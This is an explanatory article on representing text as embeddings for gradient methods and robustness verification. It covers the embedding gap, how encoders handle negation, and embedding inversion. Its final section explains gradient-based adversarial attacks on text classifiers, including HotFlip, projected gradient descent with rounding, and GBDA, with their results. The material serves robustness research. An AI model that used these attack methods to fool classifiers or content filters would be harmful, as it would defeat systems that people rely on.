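# Representing text as vectors for gradient methods and robustness verification

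## Why gradient methods need text as numbers

A text classifier sorts pieces of writing into a fixed set of classes. For example, a sentiment classifier labels a film review "positive" or "negative" and gives a probability for each. Most text classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear functions. Training sets the constants in the chain, called weights, using examples that people have labelled.

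A classifier can do well on ordinary reviews and still change its answer when someone rewords one. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) trained a network, small and old by current standards, on IMDB film reviews and reached 90% accuracy on unseen reviews. The network classed one review, which complained of "terrible acting, terrible plot", as negative with 78.0% confidence. When they replaced "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters", the output became positive with 59.8% confidence. Twenty volunteers labelled 100 reviews altered in this way, and 92.3% of their responses matched the original sentiment.

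People who rely on a text classifier want to know whether a harmless rewording can change its answer and, if a search finds no such rewording, whether they can prove that none exists. Checking every version is infeasible, since a review with 20 replaceable words and eight synonyms for each has 9²⁰ versions, or about 10¹⁹. Gradient methods instead calculate which small change to an input would change the output most, and verifiers calculate bounds on the output over a whole region of inputs. Both need inputs that can change by small amounts, but text consists of discrete symbols. The usual solution is to represent each word, token or sentence as an embedding, a vector of real numbers.

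### A derivative that does not exist

Before a network can process a review, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. For simplicity, we treat every token as a whole word.

The loss, L, is a number that measures how badly the network's output fits the correct label. A common choice is L = −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. For the review above, p fell from 0.780 to 0.402, so the loss rose from about 0.25 to 0.91. The gradient of the loss is the list of its derivatives, one for each number that the loss depends on. Each derivative is a limit:

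dL/dx = lim (L(x + h) − L(x)) / h, as h shrinks to 0.

The derivative of L at x is defined as a limit, which requires a value of L at x + h for every small h. If x is the number 3.0, x + h is also a number, such as 3.001. If x is the word "terrible", adding 0.001 to it has no meaning, so the derivative is undefined. Software for computing gradients has the same restriction. *Introduction to gradients and automatic differentiation*, a guide to the widely used neural network library TensorFlow, includes an example where requesting the gradient of x² at 3.0 returns 6.0. The same request for the integer 10 returns a warning and no gradient. TensorFlow cannot differentiate with respect to strings either.

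One could number the words in a vocabulary and then convert each integer to a decimal, such as 10 to 10.0. The table uses a vocabulary of three words, and the embeddings in its last column are made up for illustration.

| Word | Number n | One-hot vector v | Embedding x |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0.2) |
| terrible | 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (−0.8, 0.3) |
| great | 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (1.0, 0.4) |

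Suppose a list numbers "good" 1, "terrible" 2 and "great" 3. The simplest classifier computes a score wn + b from a word's number n, with weights w and b, and classifies the word as positive when the score is above zero. The score for "terrible" is the average of the other two, so if "good" and "great" are classified as positive, "terrible" is too, whatever the weights. A deeper network can work around this, but only by undoing the list's arbitrary order. The derivative with respect to n exists but is useless, because it only indicates whether to move from "terrible" towards "good" or towards "great", and reshuffling the list would put different words on either side.

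One-hot vectors remove the false order. Each has a 1 at its word's position in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else, so any two are the same distance (√2) apart. A linear score now has a separate weight for every word, so it can distinguish "terrible" from the other two. But the vectors are long and don't capture any similarity between words. In a university lecture, Krishna (2026) gives the example of "motel" and "hotel", near-synonyms whose vectors are as far apart as any other pair and have one entry per vocabulary word, perhaps 500,000 or more.

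An embedding matrix E shortens the vectors. It has one row for each word in the vocabulary and d columns, where d is the length of an embedding, and the lookup is

x = Eᵀv.

For "terrible", the product is 0·(0.9, 0.2) + 1·(−0.8, 0.3) + 0·(1.0, 0.4) = (−0.8, 0.3), which is the second row. In practice, software fetches the row directly, which is equivalent according to course slides from CMU (2026). Multiplication is the more useful description here because it can be differentiated. The next section covers how training finds good values for E. For a whole review, the network receives the embeddings of all its words in order. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) used 256 numbers per word on the IMDB reviews, which average 239 words, so a typical review became a vector of about 61,000 numbers.

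### How the gradient reaches the input

Write g for ∂L/∂x, the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding. The chain rule gives g as a product of derivatives, taken layer by layer from the loss back to x, and every layer in between works on real numbers, so nothing blocks the calculation. One more step reaches v. A small change dv in the one-hot vector changes x by Eᵀdv, and so changes the loss by g·(Eᵀdv), which equals (Eg)·dv. Therefore

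∂L/∂v = Eg.

Suppose the input is "terrible", the correct label is "negative", and g = (0.5, 0.1). Then Eg = (0.47, −0.37, 0.54). Each entry is the dot product of one word's embedding with g. The largest entry is for "great", so mixing in a little of "great" raises the loss faster than mixing in either of the other two words. Search algorithms, described later, use these numbers to choose substitutions.

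Mixing a little of "great" into "terrible" can mean setting v = (0, 0.9, 0.1), for which the lookup gives x = (−0.62, 0.31). The network can process that vector like any other, though no word in the vocabulary has it as an embedding. Alzantot and colleagues write that one cannot compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input words, and Miyato and colleagues write that the set of one-hot vectors does not admit infinitesimal changes. Both statements are correct, but Eg is still well defined because it is the gradient of a function that agrees with the classifier wherever v stands for a word and also has values everywhere in between. Eg measures the slope at "terrible", so the loss at "great", which is far away, may differ a good deal from what that slope predicts.

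### Training needs less than searching does

People often give "networks need numbers" as the whole reason for embeddings, and this runs together two different requirements.

Training keeps the inputs fixed and adjusts the weights. For the score wn + b, the derivative with respect to w is n, which exists even under the useless numbering. So training only needs the inputs to be numbers, and the values between word 2 and word 3 don't have to mean anything. TensorFlow's defaults reflect this. The library tracks gradients for a model's trainable variables, but not for a constant input unless the programmer explicitly asks for it to be "watched". The embedding matrix is usually one of the things that training adjusts. Its gradient is vgᵀ, which is zero except in the row of the word that occurred, so training can shift the embedding of "terrible" by a tiny amount without changing the word.

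A search over inputs keeps the weights fixed and changes the input, the reverse of training. A proof about a region of inputs must also let the input vary, because it covers every point in that region. Both therefore depend on the points between words, which have no useful meaning when words are simply numbered or listed as one-hot vectors.

Miyato and colleagues used gradients with respect to inputs to train a text classifier. They joined a review's embeddings into one long vector s, computed g = ∇ₛ log p(y | s) for the correct label y, and added −εg/‖g‖₂ to s. To a first approximation, this step lowers the probability of the correct label more than any other step of length ε. They then trained the network to classify the shifted vector correctly too. They rescaled the embeddings first, because the network could otherwise make any fixed step negligible by learning larger embeddings. The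 error rate on IMDB fell from 7.39% to 6.21%. Random steps on the same labelled reviews reduced it only to 7.20%, so the gradient's direction carries information about the classifier. The researchers did not present the method as a defence against attackers, because the shifted embedding corresponds to no word, and an attacker presumably types text and has no access to the embedding layer.

### Why images are easier

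Many of these methods come from work on images, where there is little gap between input and vector because a digital photograph is already a vector of brightness values. Adding a tiny amount to every value gives another photograph that a viewer could not tell from the first. *NLP verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) describes every point in the vector space as a valid image. This is slightly idealised, since image files store brightness in whole steps and most random grids of pixels are noise, but it holds well enough close to a real photograph.

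*PerturbScore* (2023) notes that, with text, one can add continuous changes only to the output of the embedding layer. The changed vector need not correspond to any word. A finite vocabulary gives only finitely many texts of a given length, so their embeddings take up no volume in the surrounding space. Embedding whole sentences doesn't help, because the set of all possible strings is countable, and a countable set of points also has no volume. Attackers who change embeddings must therefore convert the results back to text. *SemAttack* (2022) maps its altered embeddings back to tokens, and *Elephant in the Room* (2020) mentions searching for the word nearest to the altered vector.

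A small change is also harder to define for text than for photographs, where a limit on distance is a fair proxy for "looks the same". *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) rightly treats the lack of a similarly ready constraint for text as a separate problem from discreteness, since solving one does not solve the other. For example, a method that always produced real words could still replace "good" with "terrible".

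### Robustness and its verification

Let enc be the encoder, the function that turns a text into its embedding, and let N be the network that assigns a class to an embedding. The full system computes N(enc(s)) for a sentence s. Robustness means that the answer stays the same under every permitted perturbation, that is, every permitted change to the input, and one can state it at two levels:

- For text: N(enc(s′)) is the same class for every s′ in a set P(s) of permitted rewordings of s.
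- For vectors: N(x) is the same class for every x in a region S of the embedding space.

If S contains enc(s′) for every permitted rewording s′ in P(s), then a proof that N gives the right class throughout S also proves that N classifies every permitted rewording correctly. If the encoding of some permitted rewording falls outside S, the proof does not cover that rewording.

The most familiar region is the ε-ball, the set of all vectors within distance ε of a given vector x̂:

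B(x̂, ε) = {x : ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε}.

When distance means the largest change in any one coordinate (the ℓ∞ norm), the "ball" is a cube in which each coordinate runs from x̂ⱼ − ε to x̂ⱼ + ε. For "terrible" in the toy vocabulary, with ε = 0.1, the ball is a square that runs from −0.9 to −0.7 in the first coordinate and from 0.2 to 0.4 in the second. The other two words lie far outside, and "good" enters only when ε reaches 1.7. A proof of robustness for ε = 0.1 therefore covers infinitely many vectors but only one word, and running the classifier once on that word would be just as informative about it.

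Verification means proving that a network gives the required answer on every point of a stated region. Testing cannot do this because the region has infinitely many points, so a verifier has to reason about all of them together. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it reports a proof. A complete verifier, given enough time, always returns either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete one may return "unknown", typically because its bounds are wider than the network's true range of outputs and span two classes. Some verifiers are probabilistic, and Casadio and colleagues put their usual chance of a false proof at 0.01%. Many tools search for an input with a forbidden output, so a result of "false" means that no such input exists and the property holds.

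### The embedding gap

Soundness covers the behavior of N on the region S, but not which sentences enc places in S. The embedding gap is the mismatch between regions of vectors and the sets of sentences they are meant to represent. Casadio and colleagues use the term in two senses.

The gap is that enc has no inverse on most of the space, because most vectors there do not correspond to any sentence. Researchers have found that usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a verified region map back to valid sentences. A proof can therefore be correct but cover almost no real sentences, as with the square around "terrible". A verifier may also reject a region where the classifier handles every real sentence correctly, because it finds a counterexample at a vector that no text maps to.

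An encoder may also place texts with different meanings close together, which is easy to see with single words. In the IMDB network that Miyato and colleagues trained without gradient steps, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good" because the two words fit the same grammatical slots. Training with gradient steps moved "bad" to 19th, which helps but doesn't guarantee anything about other pairs.

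Casadio and colleagues consider whole sentences sent to a chatbot that must recognise when a user asks whether it is human. They asked Vicuna, a language model, to rephrase questions from their data, including "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One rephrasing was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. Suppose that the embedding of this rephrasing falls inside a region around the embedding of the original, and that a verifier proves the network robust there. The proof is valid, but it guarantees that the network will misclassify the rephrasing by giving it the same label as the original.

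## How word and sentence embeddings are made, and what meaning they keep

An encoder's training determines how it arranges texts, including whether it places the Vicuna rephrasing near the original question. Today's sentence encoders look up a fixed vector for each token, adjust each vector based on the others, and combine the results into one vector. Researchers developed these steps in roughly that order.

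### Fixed word vectors

Word2vec learns a vector for each word from ordinary text without labels. In the version that Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) gave in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, software goes through the text and pairs each word w with every word c that occurs within a few positions of it. Each word has an embedding x, which it uses as the central word, and a second vector z, which it uses as a neighbour. For every observed pair the software also draws m random words r₁, …, rₘ, and training adjusts the vectors to increase

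log σ(z(c)·x(w)) + Σᵢ log σ(−z(rᵢ)·x(w)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The total rises when the dot product is high for words that really occurred together and low for random pairs.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which dot products are best. Let p(c|w) be the share of w's neighbours that are c, and q(c) the chance that a random draw gives c. Write t for z(c)·x(w). Per neighbour of w, the terms that contain t average p(c|w) log σ(t) + m q(c) log σ(−t). Setting the derivative to zero gives p(c|w)(1 − σ(t)) = m q(c) σ(t), and therefore

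z(c)·x(w) = log(p(c|w)/q(c)) − log m.

If "acting" makes up 1% of the neighbours of "terrible" and 0.1% of random draws, and m = 5, the best dot product is log 10 − log 5, or about 0.69. An embedding with a few hundred numbers can't match every target, so training finds a compromise. The targets reflect only neighbour frequencies, so two words that have the same neighbours in the same proportions have the same targets and end up with nearly the same embedding.

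GloVe, from Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), starts from a table of counts instead. If Xᵢⱼ measures how often word j occurs near word i, training minimises

Σᵢⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ)(xᵢ·zⱼ + aᵢ + bⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)².

The constants aᵢ and bⱼ account for how common each word is overall, and f gives rare pairs less weight and caps the weight of very common ones. The method is different, but it uses the same information about which words occur near each other.

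### Measuring closeness

People usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖).

Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. In the toy vocabulary from earlier, "good" was (0.9, 0.2), "great" was (1.0, 0.4) and "terrible" was (−0.8, 0.3). For "good" and "great", the dot product is 0.9 + 0.08 = 0.98 and the lengths are 0.922 and 1.077, so the cosine is 0.99. For "good" and "terrible", the dot product is −0.66 and the cosine is −0.84.

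Many encoders scale every embedding to length 1. The distance between two embeddings then determines their cosine, and vice versa, because ‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2cos(a, b). We can therefore convert a measured cosine into the radius of a ball. For example, a cosine of 0.96 corresponds to a radius of 0.28.

### Why opposites end up close together

Real vectors separate "good" and "terrible" less clearly than the toy vectors, where the two words point in nearly opposite directions. In real text, both words appear after "the film was", after "very" and before "acting". Training on neighbouring words therefore moves their vectors closer together, which is also why "bad" was so near "good" in Miyato and colleagues' network. Neighbouring words carry some information about sentiment, but much less than about topic and grammar.

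Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) proposed a repair in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*. It takes finished word vectors and lists of synonyms and antonyms from dictionaries, then moves the vectors to reduce a sum of three penalties. With distance defined as d = 1 − cos:

- Each antonym pair costs max(0, 1 − d), so it stops costing anything once the two vectors are at right angles.
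- Each synonym pair costs d, which pulls the two vectors into line.
- Each pair of words that were close at the start costs something if the words drift further apart, so that the rest of the arrangement survives.

If "good" and "bad" start with a cosine of 0.7, the antonym penalty is 0.7 and shrinks to zero as the cosine falls to zero. Before counter-fitting, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" in the GloVe vectors included "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Afterwards, they were words such as "costly" and "overpriced". Alzantot and colleagues therefore drew their replacement words from counter-fitted vectors, and substitution lists for verification often come from such vectors too.

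The repair affects only the word pairs on the lists and any other words whose vectors move with them. Each word also still has the same vector in every sentence, so "good" has the same embedding in "good acting" and "not good acting".

### Token vectors that depend on the sentence

A transformer, the network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*, removes that last restriction. It starts with a fixed embedding for each token and adds a vector that encodes the token's position. In every layer, each token i then computes a score for each token j,

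sᵢⱼ = (Qxᵢ)·(Kxⱼ)/√d,

where Q and K are matrices that training sets and d is the length of the vectors Qxᵢ and Kxⱼ. A function called softmax turns the scores for token i into positive weights αᵢⱼ that add up to 1, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. The token's new vector is xᵢ + Σⱼ αᵢⱼVxⱼ, where V is another trained matrix. A small network then transforms each vector separately, and the next layer repeats the process. (Real transformers run several sets of Q, K and V side by side and rescale the vectors between steps.)

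In the phrase "not good", suppose the scores for "good" are 1 for "not" and 0 for itself, which give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If Vx is (−1, 0) for "not" and (0.9, 0.2) for "good", the weighted sum is (−0.49, 0.05). Adding this to the vector for "good" moves it from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.41, 0.25). A different word in place of "not" would have moved it elsewhere. Because each token's vector depends on the other tokens, a perturbation of one input embedding spreads to their vectors too, which makes transformers hard to verify.

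A transformer can represent negation, but whether it learns to depends on its training. BERT, by Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2019), learned by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides. If the hidden word comes after "the film was", "good" and "bad" fit equally well unless the rest of the review shows which is right.

### One vector for a sentence

An encoder combines its token vectors into a single vector by pooling them. Mean pooling averages the token vectors, and last-token pooling keeps only the final one. Pooling alone works badly. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) reported in *Sentence-BERT* that averaged BERT vectors were often worse for measuring similarity than averaged GloVe vectors, presumably because BERT was not trained to produce useful distances between sentences.

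Sentence-BERT trains an encoder on pairs of sentences. Both sentences pass through the same network and mean pooling, which gives vectors u and v, and a small classifier uses u, v and |u − v| to predict whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. After training, Sentence-BERT discards the classifier and compares sentences by the cosine of their vectors. This is also much faster than comparing sentences with BERT, which has to process each pair jointly. Finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences takes BERT about 50 million runs, while Sentence-BERT needs one run per sentence.

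Most encoders now train with a contrastive loss. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, gives the usual form. For a text A, a matching text P and a set of candidates D that includes P,

L = −log( exp(cos(A, P)/τ) / Σ_D exp(cos(A, D)/τ) ),

with τ = 0.05. If P has cosine 0.9 and the only other candidate has 0.8, the fraction is e¹⁸/(e¹⁸ + e¹⁶) = 0.88, so even a gap of 0.1 counts for a lot. The choice of wrong candidates matters more than the formula. Most of them are texts about something else, and an encoder can reject those by topic without ever attending to a "not".

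These methods date from 2013 to 2019, but the same basic recipe is still used. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) turns a pretrained network into a sentence encoder with mean pooling and a million training triplets, each made of a search query, a relevant passage and a misleading one. The main change is in the underlying network. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) separates encoders such as E5 and BGE, which descend from BERT, from newer ones such as Qwen3-Embedding and NV-Embed-v2, which start from language models that predict the next token. The 24 encoders in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) include Qwen3-Embedding in sizes up to 8 billion parameters, Microsoft's harrier-oss-v1 and EmbeddingGemma. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) points out that what a model's "similarity" measures depends entirely on its training task.

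### Negation and reversed roles

In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) took sentence pairs that people had scored for similarity and used a tool to negate the first sentence of each pair. In one pair, the original was "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and the paraphrase was "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". For eight of nine encoders, the negated sentence had a higher cosine similarity to the original than the paraphrase did, and for the ninth the two were tied.

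Over the whole dataset, Cao found the negation closer than the other sentence in 99.27% of pairs that people had rated as unrelated. That is reasonable, since a sentence and its negation at least share a topic. More tellingly, the paraphrase was closer than the negation in only 77.25% of pairs that people had rated almost equivalent.

In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) tested 29 mostly small encoders on five kinds of change. Their software converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, edits the graph, and generates a new sentence from it. They kept only sentences that a separate model judged, with over 90% confidence, to contradict the original. Two people then checked 200 of these and agreed that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of them. The table shows how often the altered sentence was at least as close to the original as a true paraphrase was, with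 illustrative examples.

| Change | Example, from "The big snake bites the tiger" | Altered sentence at least as close |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | The small snake bites the tiger | 30.96% |
| Negation | The big snake doesn't bite the tiger | 29.17% |
| Swapped roles | The tiger bites the big snake | 20.84% |
| Detail removed | The big snake bites | 10.33% |
| More general word | The big animal bites the tiger | 8.69% |

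The results depended heavily on the paraphrases. The best encoder, sentence-t5-large, had a combined accuracy score of 0.95 when the paraphrases shared most of their words with the original, but 0.80 when they shared fewer. It is therefore unclear how much of the result is due to negation and how much to shared wording.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tried to separate the effect of meaning from the effect of wording. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, and rephrase it by changing most of the words. When Frias compared natural reversals with natural rephrasings, the reversal moved the embedding less in all 180 comparisons. With the amount of shared wording matched, the reversal moved it more in 29 of 36. The two best of nine encoder configurations then ranked a faithful pair above a reversed one 79–90% of the time, where guessing gives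 50%. The study is small, with one author and 80 sentence pairs, but it is good evidence against the common claim that embeddings can't represent negation.

This is less reassuring for verification, because nobody can match the wording of the rephrasings users type, and without that matching, sentences with reversed meaning are closer to the original than faithful rewrites are. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" in one of Frias's sentences gave a cosine similarity of 0.9608 between the two versions, a distance of about 0.28 if the vectors have length 1.

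Word order has a clearer effect, at least on contextual embeddings. Averaging fixed word vectors without position information gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same embedding. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) compared texts with shuffled copies. When all the words were shuffled, the cosine similarity fell to 0.724 for BERT and 0.729 for the contextual vectors of T5, another transformer, but stayed near 0.90 for T5's fixed token vectors. This test is crude, because an embedding that reflects a full shuffle can still fail to reflect a swap of two nouns, as the 20.84% in the table suggests.

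### Small changes of fact

Adeola's test set pairs each text with two variants, a copy that changes one fact, such as replacing a magnesium surface with a beryllium one, and a faithful rewrite in a different style. An encoder with 80 million parameters placed the altered copy closer to the original than the rewrite in 99.58% of 8,327 cases. The average cosine similarity to the original was 0.9919 for the altered copy and 0.8269 for the rewrite, which correspond to distances of 0.13 and 0.59 for vectors of length 1. A ball around the original's vector wide enough to include a typical rewrite would therefore also include a typical altered copy.

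The 99.58% comes from one small encoder, tested on rewrites that averaged 574 words against 116 for the originals, so it is not an error rate for ordinary paraphrases. Length explains only part of the result, because the altered copies still led by 0.12 on average in the quarter of cases with the least padding.

Numbers are difficult even without that confound. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, wrote 1,000 synthetic questions about finance, such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differ only in the figure (a 20% stake or a 5% stake). Thirteen encoders placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time on average, where guessing gives 50%. Encoders built on large language models averaged 56%. The best single result was 74.2%, from NV-Embed-v2 on decimals such as 0.8, while the average on four-digit whole numbers was 50.0%.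 However, an embedding can record the number and still fail this test, because cosine similarity must also reflect that 20 is over 15.

A low score on any of these tests means that cosine doesn't reflect a difference, but the vector may still encode it. Adeola trained simple classifiers on pairs of embeddings from the same 80-million-parameter encoder, and the better one told implication from contradiction with 87% accuracy, though some of that may come from telltale words in the dataset. So a network N may well learn to separate "withhold" from "administer" despite the small distance between them. If it does, no verifier can prove that N gives a single answer over a region that contains both, and the region has to shrink until one of them is outside.

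*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) tunes an existing encoder on examples of negation and hedging to correct the distances between its vectors, but such training can make an encoder worse at other tasks. In *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) trained four encoders with negated sentences, swapped roles and similar near-misses added to the wrong candidates. A standard score for ranking search results fell by 8–9% on three of them and by 40% on the fourth, and sentences with swapped roles still didn't separate cleanly. The researchers argue that a vector which must stay close to all of a sentence's topics tends towards the sum of their vectors, and a sum ignores order. Training took the same time with and without the near-misses, so the encoders trained with them probably saw fewer ordinary examples,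 which may account for some of the loss.

Adeola's fine-tuning involved a similar tradeoff. After fine-tuning, the faithful rewrite was closer in 29.37% of cases, up from 0.42%, but precision at finding texts with the same source in a large pool fell from 98.84% to 88.36%. Cao instead leaves the encoder unchanged and gives more weight to the coordinates that best distinguish negations from paraphrases, but only for tasks where negation matters.

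### Different texts, different vectors

Casadio and colleagues describe the embedding function as not invertible. An encoder is invertible only if it has two separate properties. It must be injective, meaning that different texts always get different vectors, and surjective, meaning that every vector comes from some text.

Transformers that predict the next token are almost certainly injective, meaning that they give different texts different vectors at the last position. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves this by fixing two different texts, s and s′, and treating the squared distance between their vectors as a function h(θ) of the model's weights θ. This function is analytic (it equals its own power series around every point), so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. The researchers construct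 one choice of weights for which h is not zero. The weights that give the two texts the same vector therefore have no volume, and random starting weights miss them with probability 1. The paper also shows that gradient descent cannot move a spread-out distribution of weights onto such a set, so training doesn't create collisions either.

To check this on real models, they compared 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two with the same vector. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.620 apart. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers a text by trying candidate tokens from left to right until the resulting vectors match. It reconstructed 100 texts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without an error, taking 28 seconds each on average. But it needs the vectors at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from only the last vector to future work.

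A sentence encoder outputs only one vector, and the theorem doesn't cover mean pooling over BERT-style networks. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025) says that pooling makes the mapping not one-to-one. This is true for averages of fixed word vectors, as the example of the dog and the man shows. With contextual vectors, two different sentences would probably rarely have exactly the same vector, though this is a guess.

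Text can still be approximately recovered from its embedding. Vec2text, an earlier method, trains a separate network for each encoder to turn its embeddings back into text. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) reports that Vec2text is highly accurate and introduces ZSinvert, which recovers the key meaning of a text without training for each new encoder. A stored embedding can therefore reveal what someone wrote, which is a privacy risk. These results are also further evidence that embeddings hold more detail than cosine similarity suggests.

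### Why this leaves the embedding gap open

No encoder is surjective, because countably many texts cannot fill a continuous space. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) study the same kind of language model in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* and call the vectors that no text maps to "holes". Injective encoders have holes too. For example, the function that sends each whole number to itself on the number line is injective, because no two numbers go to the same point, but it never reaches 2.5.

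An ε-ball can contain vectors that aren't the embedding of any text, and an inversion method doesn't remove them. Given such a vector, a trained inverter will still output some text, but that text's embedding will be a different vector, perhaps outside the ball.

Injectivity also guarantees no useful minimum distance between embeddings, so two texts with opposite meanings can have distinct vectors in the same small region. A proof about a region S requires a list of the texts whose embeddings lie in S, but injectivity only guarantees that each point in S is the embedding of at most one text. Finding which points correspond to a text would mean embedding the candidates, and with Llama-3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are around 10¹⁰² texts of just 20 tokens.

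## Using gradients to search for words that change a prediction

Nobody can list every text whose embedding lies in a region, so researchers often start with the easier task of finding one altered text that the classifier gets wrong. They call this search an attack, and they call its result an adversarial example if a reader would still give the text its original label.

The gradient g gives the direction to move an embedding to raise the loss, but the search must return actual words. A search can use g to estimate how much each possible word swap would change the loss, to move the embedding and then choose the nearest word, or to adjust a probability distribution over words and then sample from it.

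### Estimating the effect of a swap

If one word has embedding x and a possible replacement has embedding v, the gradient at x gives the estimate

L(v) − L(x) ≈ g·(v − x).

Suppose x = (1, 0) and g = (−2, 1). A candidate at (0.5, 0.5) has v − x = (−0.5, 0.5), so its estimate is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. A candidate at (0, −1) has v − x = (−1, −1), so its estimate is 2 − 1 = 1. A search that ranks candidates by this estimate picks the first.

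The estimate is also the difference between two entries of Eg, the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector. One forward and one backward pass through the network give g at every position. For a 239-word review and a 30,000-word vocabulary, this is enough to estimate the effect of about 7 million swaps. Computing the effects exactly would take a separate forward pass for each swap.

The estimate assumes a constant slope all the way from x to v, so its error grows roughly with the squared distance between them, which is 0.5 for the first candidate and 2 for the second. If the true change in loss is g·(v − x) − ‖v − x‖², the first swap raises the loss by 1 and the second lowers it by 1. If the squared term has a plus sign instead, the true changes are 2 and 3, and the search has picked the wrong word. The gradient at x is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. A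 common remedy is to use the estimates only to make a shortlist, then run the classifier on the shortlisted texts.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate to attack a classifier that read news articles letter by letter and sorted them into four topics. Each change alters the gradient, so making several changes requires a search over combinations. *HotFlip* used a beam search, which keeps the b most promising altered texts, recomputes the gradient for each, applies the best next changes, and repeats this r times. The search takes about br forward and backward passes.

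Changing the "d" in "mood" to a "P" changed one article's predicted label from World (57% confidence) to Sci/Tech (95% confidence). When the search could change up to 10% of the characters, it produced a wrong label with at least 90% confidence for over 90% of the articles. People's median accuracy fell only slightly, from 87.49% on the original articles to 85.71% on the altered ones.

Whole words were much harder to swap, since replacing "good" with "bad" should change the label. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed a swap only if the two words were the same part of speech and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8, and they did not replace very common words such as "the". On single sentences from film reviews (the SST dataset), one or two such swaps fooled the classifier in only 41 cases, 2% of the sentences it had classified correctly. Oddly, in two of these cases, the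 classifier changed its label for a negative review to "positive" after a positive word was replaced with a stronger one, such as "good" with "terrific".

### Moving the embedding and rounding it

Projected gradient descent, the standard attack on image classifiers, replaces the single long jump with many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π_S(xₜ + η∇L(xₜ)).

Here η is the step size and Π_S returns the nearest point in the permitted region S. If S is a cube around the original embedding, Π_S clips each coordinate to its limits. The update has a plus sign because the attack raises the loss. The term "descent" fits when the attacker minimises a quantity instead. The same steps work inside boxes of sentence vectors, but with word embeddings the attacker still has to turn the final vector into a word.

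The obvious way to turn the perturbed vector back into a word is to take the nearest word. With the original word again at (1, 0), g = (−2, 1) and η = 0.25, the step leads to (0.5, 0.25), which a cube with ε = 0.4 clips to (0.6, 0.25). The candidate at (0.5, 0.5) is 0.27 away and the original word is 0.47 away, so the word changes. With ε = 0.2, the clipped point is (0.8, 0.2), which is nearest to the original word, so the attack returns the original text. A small region therefore tends to give back the original text, and in a large one the loss at the nearest word can be far from the loss that the steps achieved. *TREATED* (2021) also criticizes projection onto valid words for reducing an attack's effectiveness.

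### Searching over probabilities

Guo and colleagues propose another approach, GBDA, in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*. It searches only over mixtures of real words. For each position i, it assigns a probability πᵢⱼ to every token j in the vocabulary and feeds the network the weighted average embedding Eᵀπᵢ. A softmax converts adjustable scores Θᵢⱼ into these probabilities. The scores can take any real values, so ordinary gradient descent can optimize them.

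A mixture such as 60% "good" and 40% "great" is still not a word, so Guo and colleagues used the Gumbel-softmax, which produces random vectors that are close to one-hot. It adds random noise nⱼ = −log(−log rⱼ) to each score, with rⱼ drawn evenly between 0 and 1. If one then took the token with the highest total, each token would win with exactly its softmax probability. Taking the highest has no useful derivative, so a second softmax replaces it:

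π̃ᵢⱼ = exp((Θᵢⱼ + nⱼ)/T) / Σₖ exp((Θᵢₖ + nₖ)/T).

Lowering the temperature T brings the vector closer to representing a single word. Suppose two words have scores of 2 and 1 and the noise adds 0.1 and 0.3, for totals of 2.1 and 1.3. With T = 1 the vector is (0.69, 0.31), and with T = 0.1 it is (0.9997, 0.0003).

The quantity to minimise has three parts. The first is a margin loss, which is positive until some wrong class outscores the right class by a set amount. The second penalises text to which a language model assigns low probability, and the third penalises distance between the contextual embeddings of the new text and the original. After 100 steps, the researchers sampled up to 100 texts from the resulting probabilities and stopped at the first one the classifier got wrong. BERT's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 2.5% on news topics and from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDB reviews.

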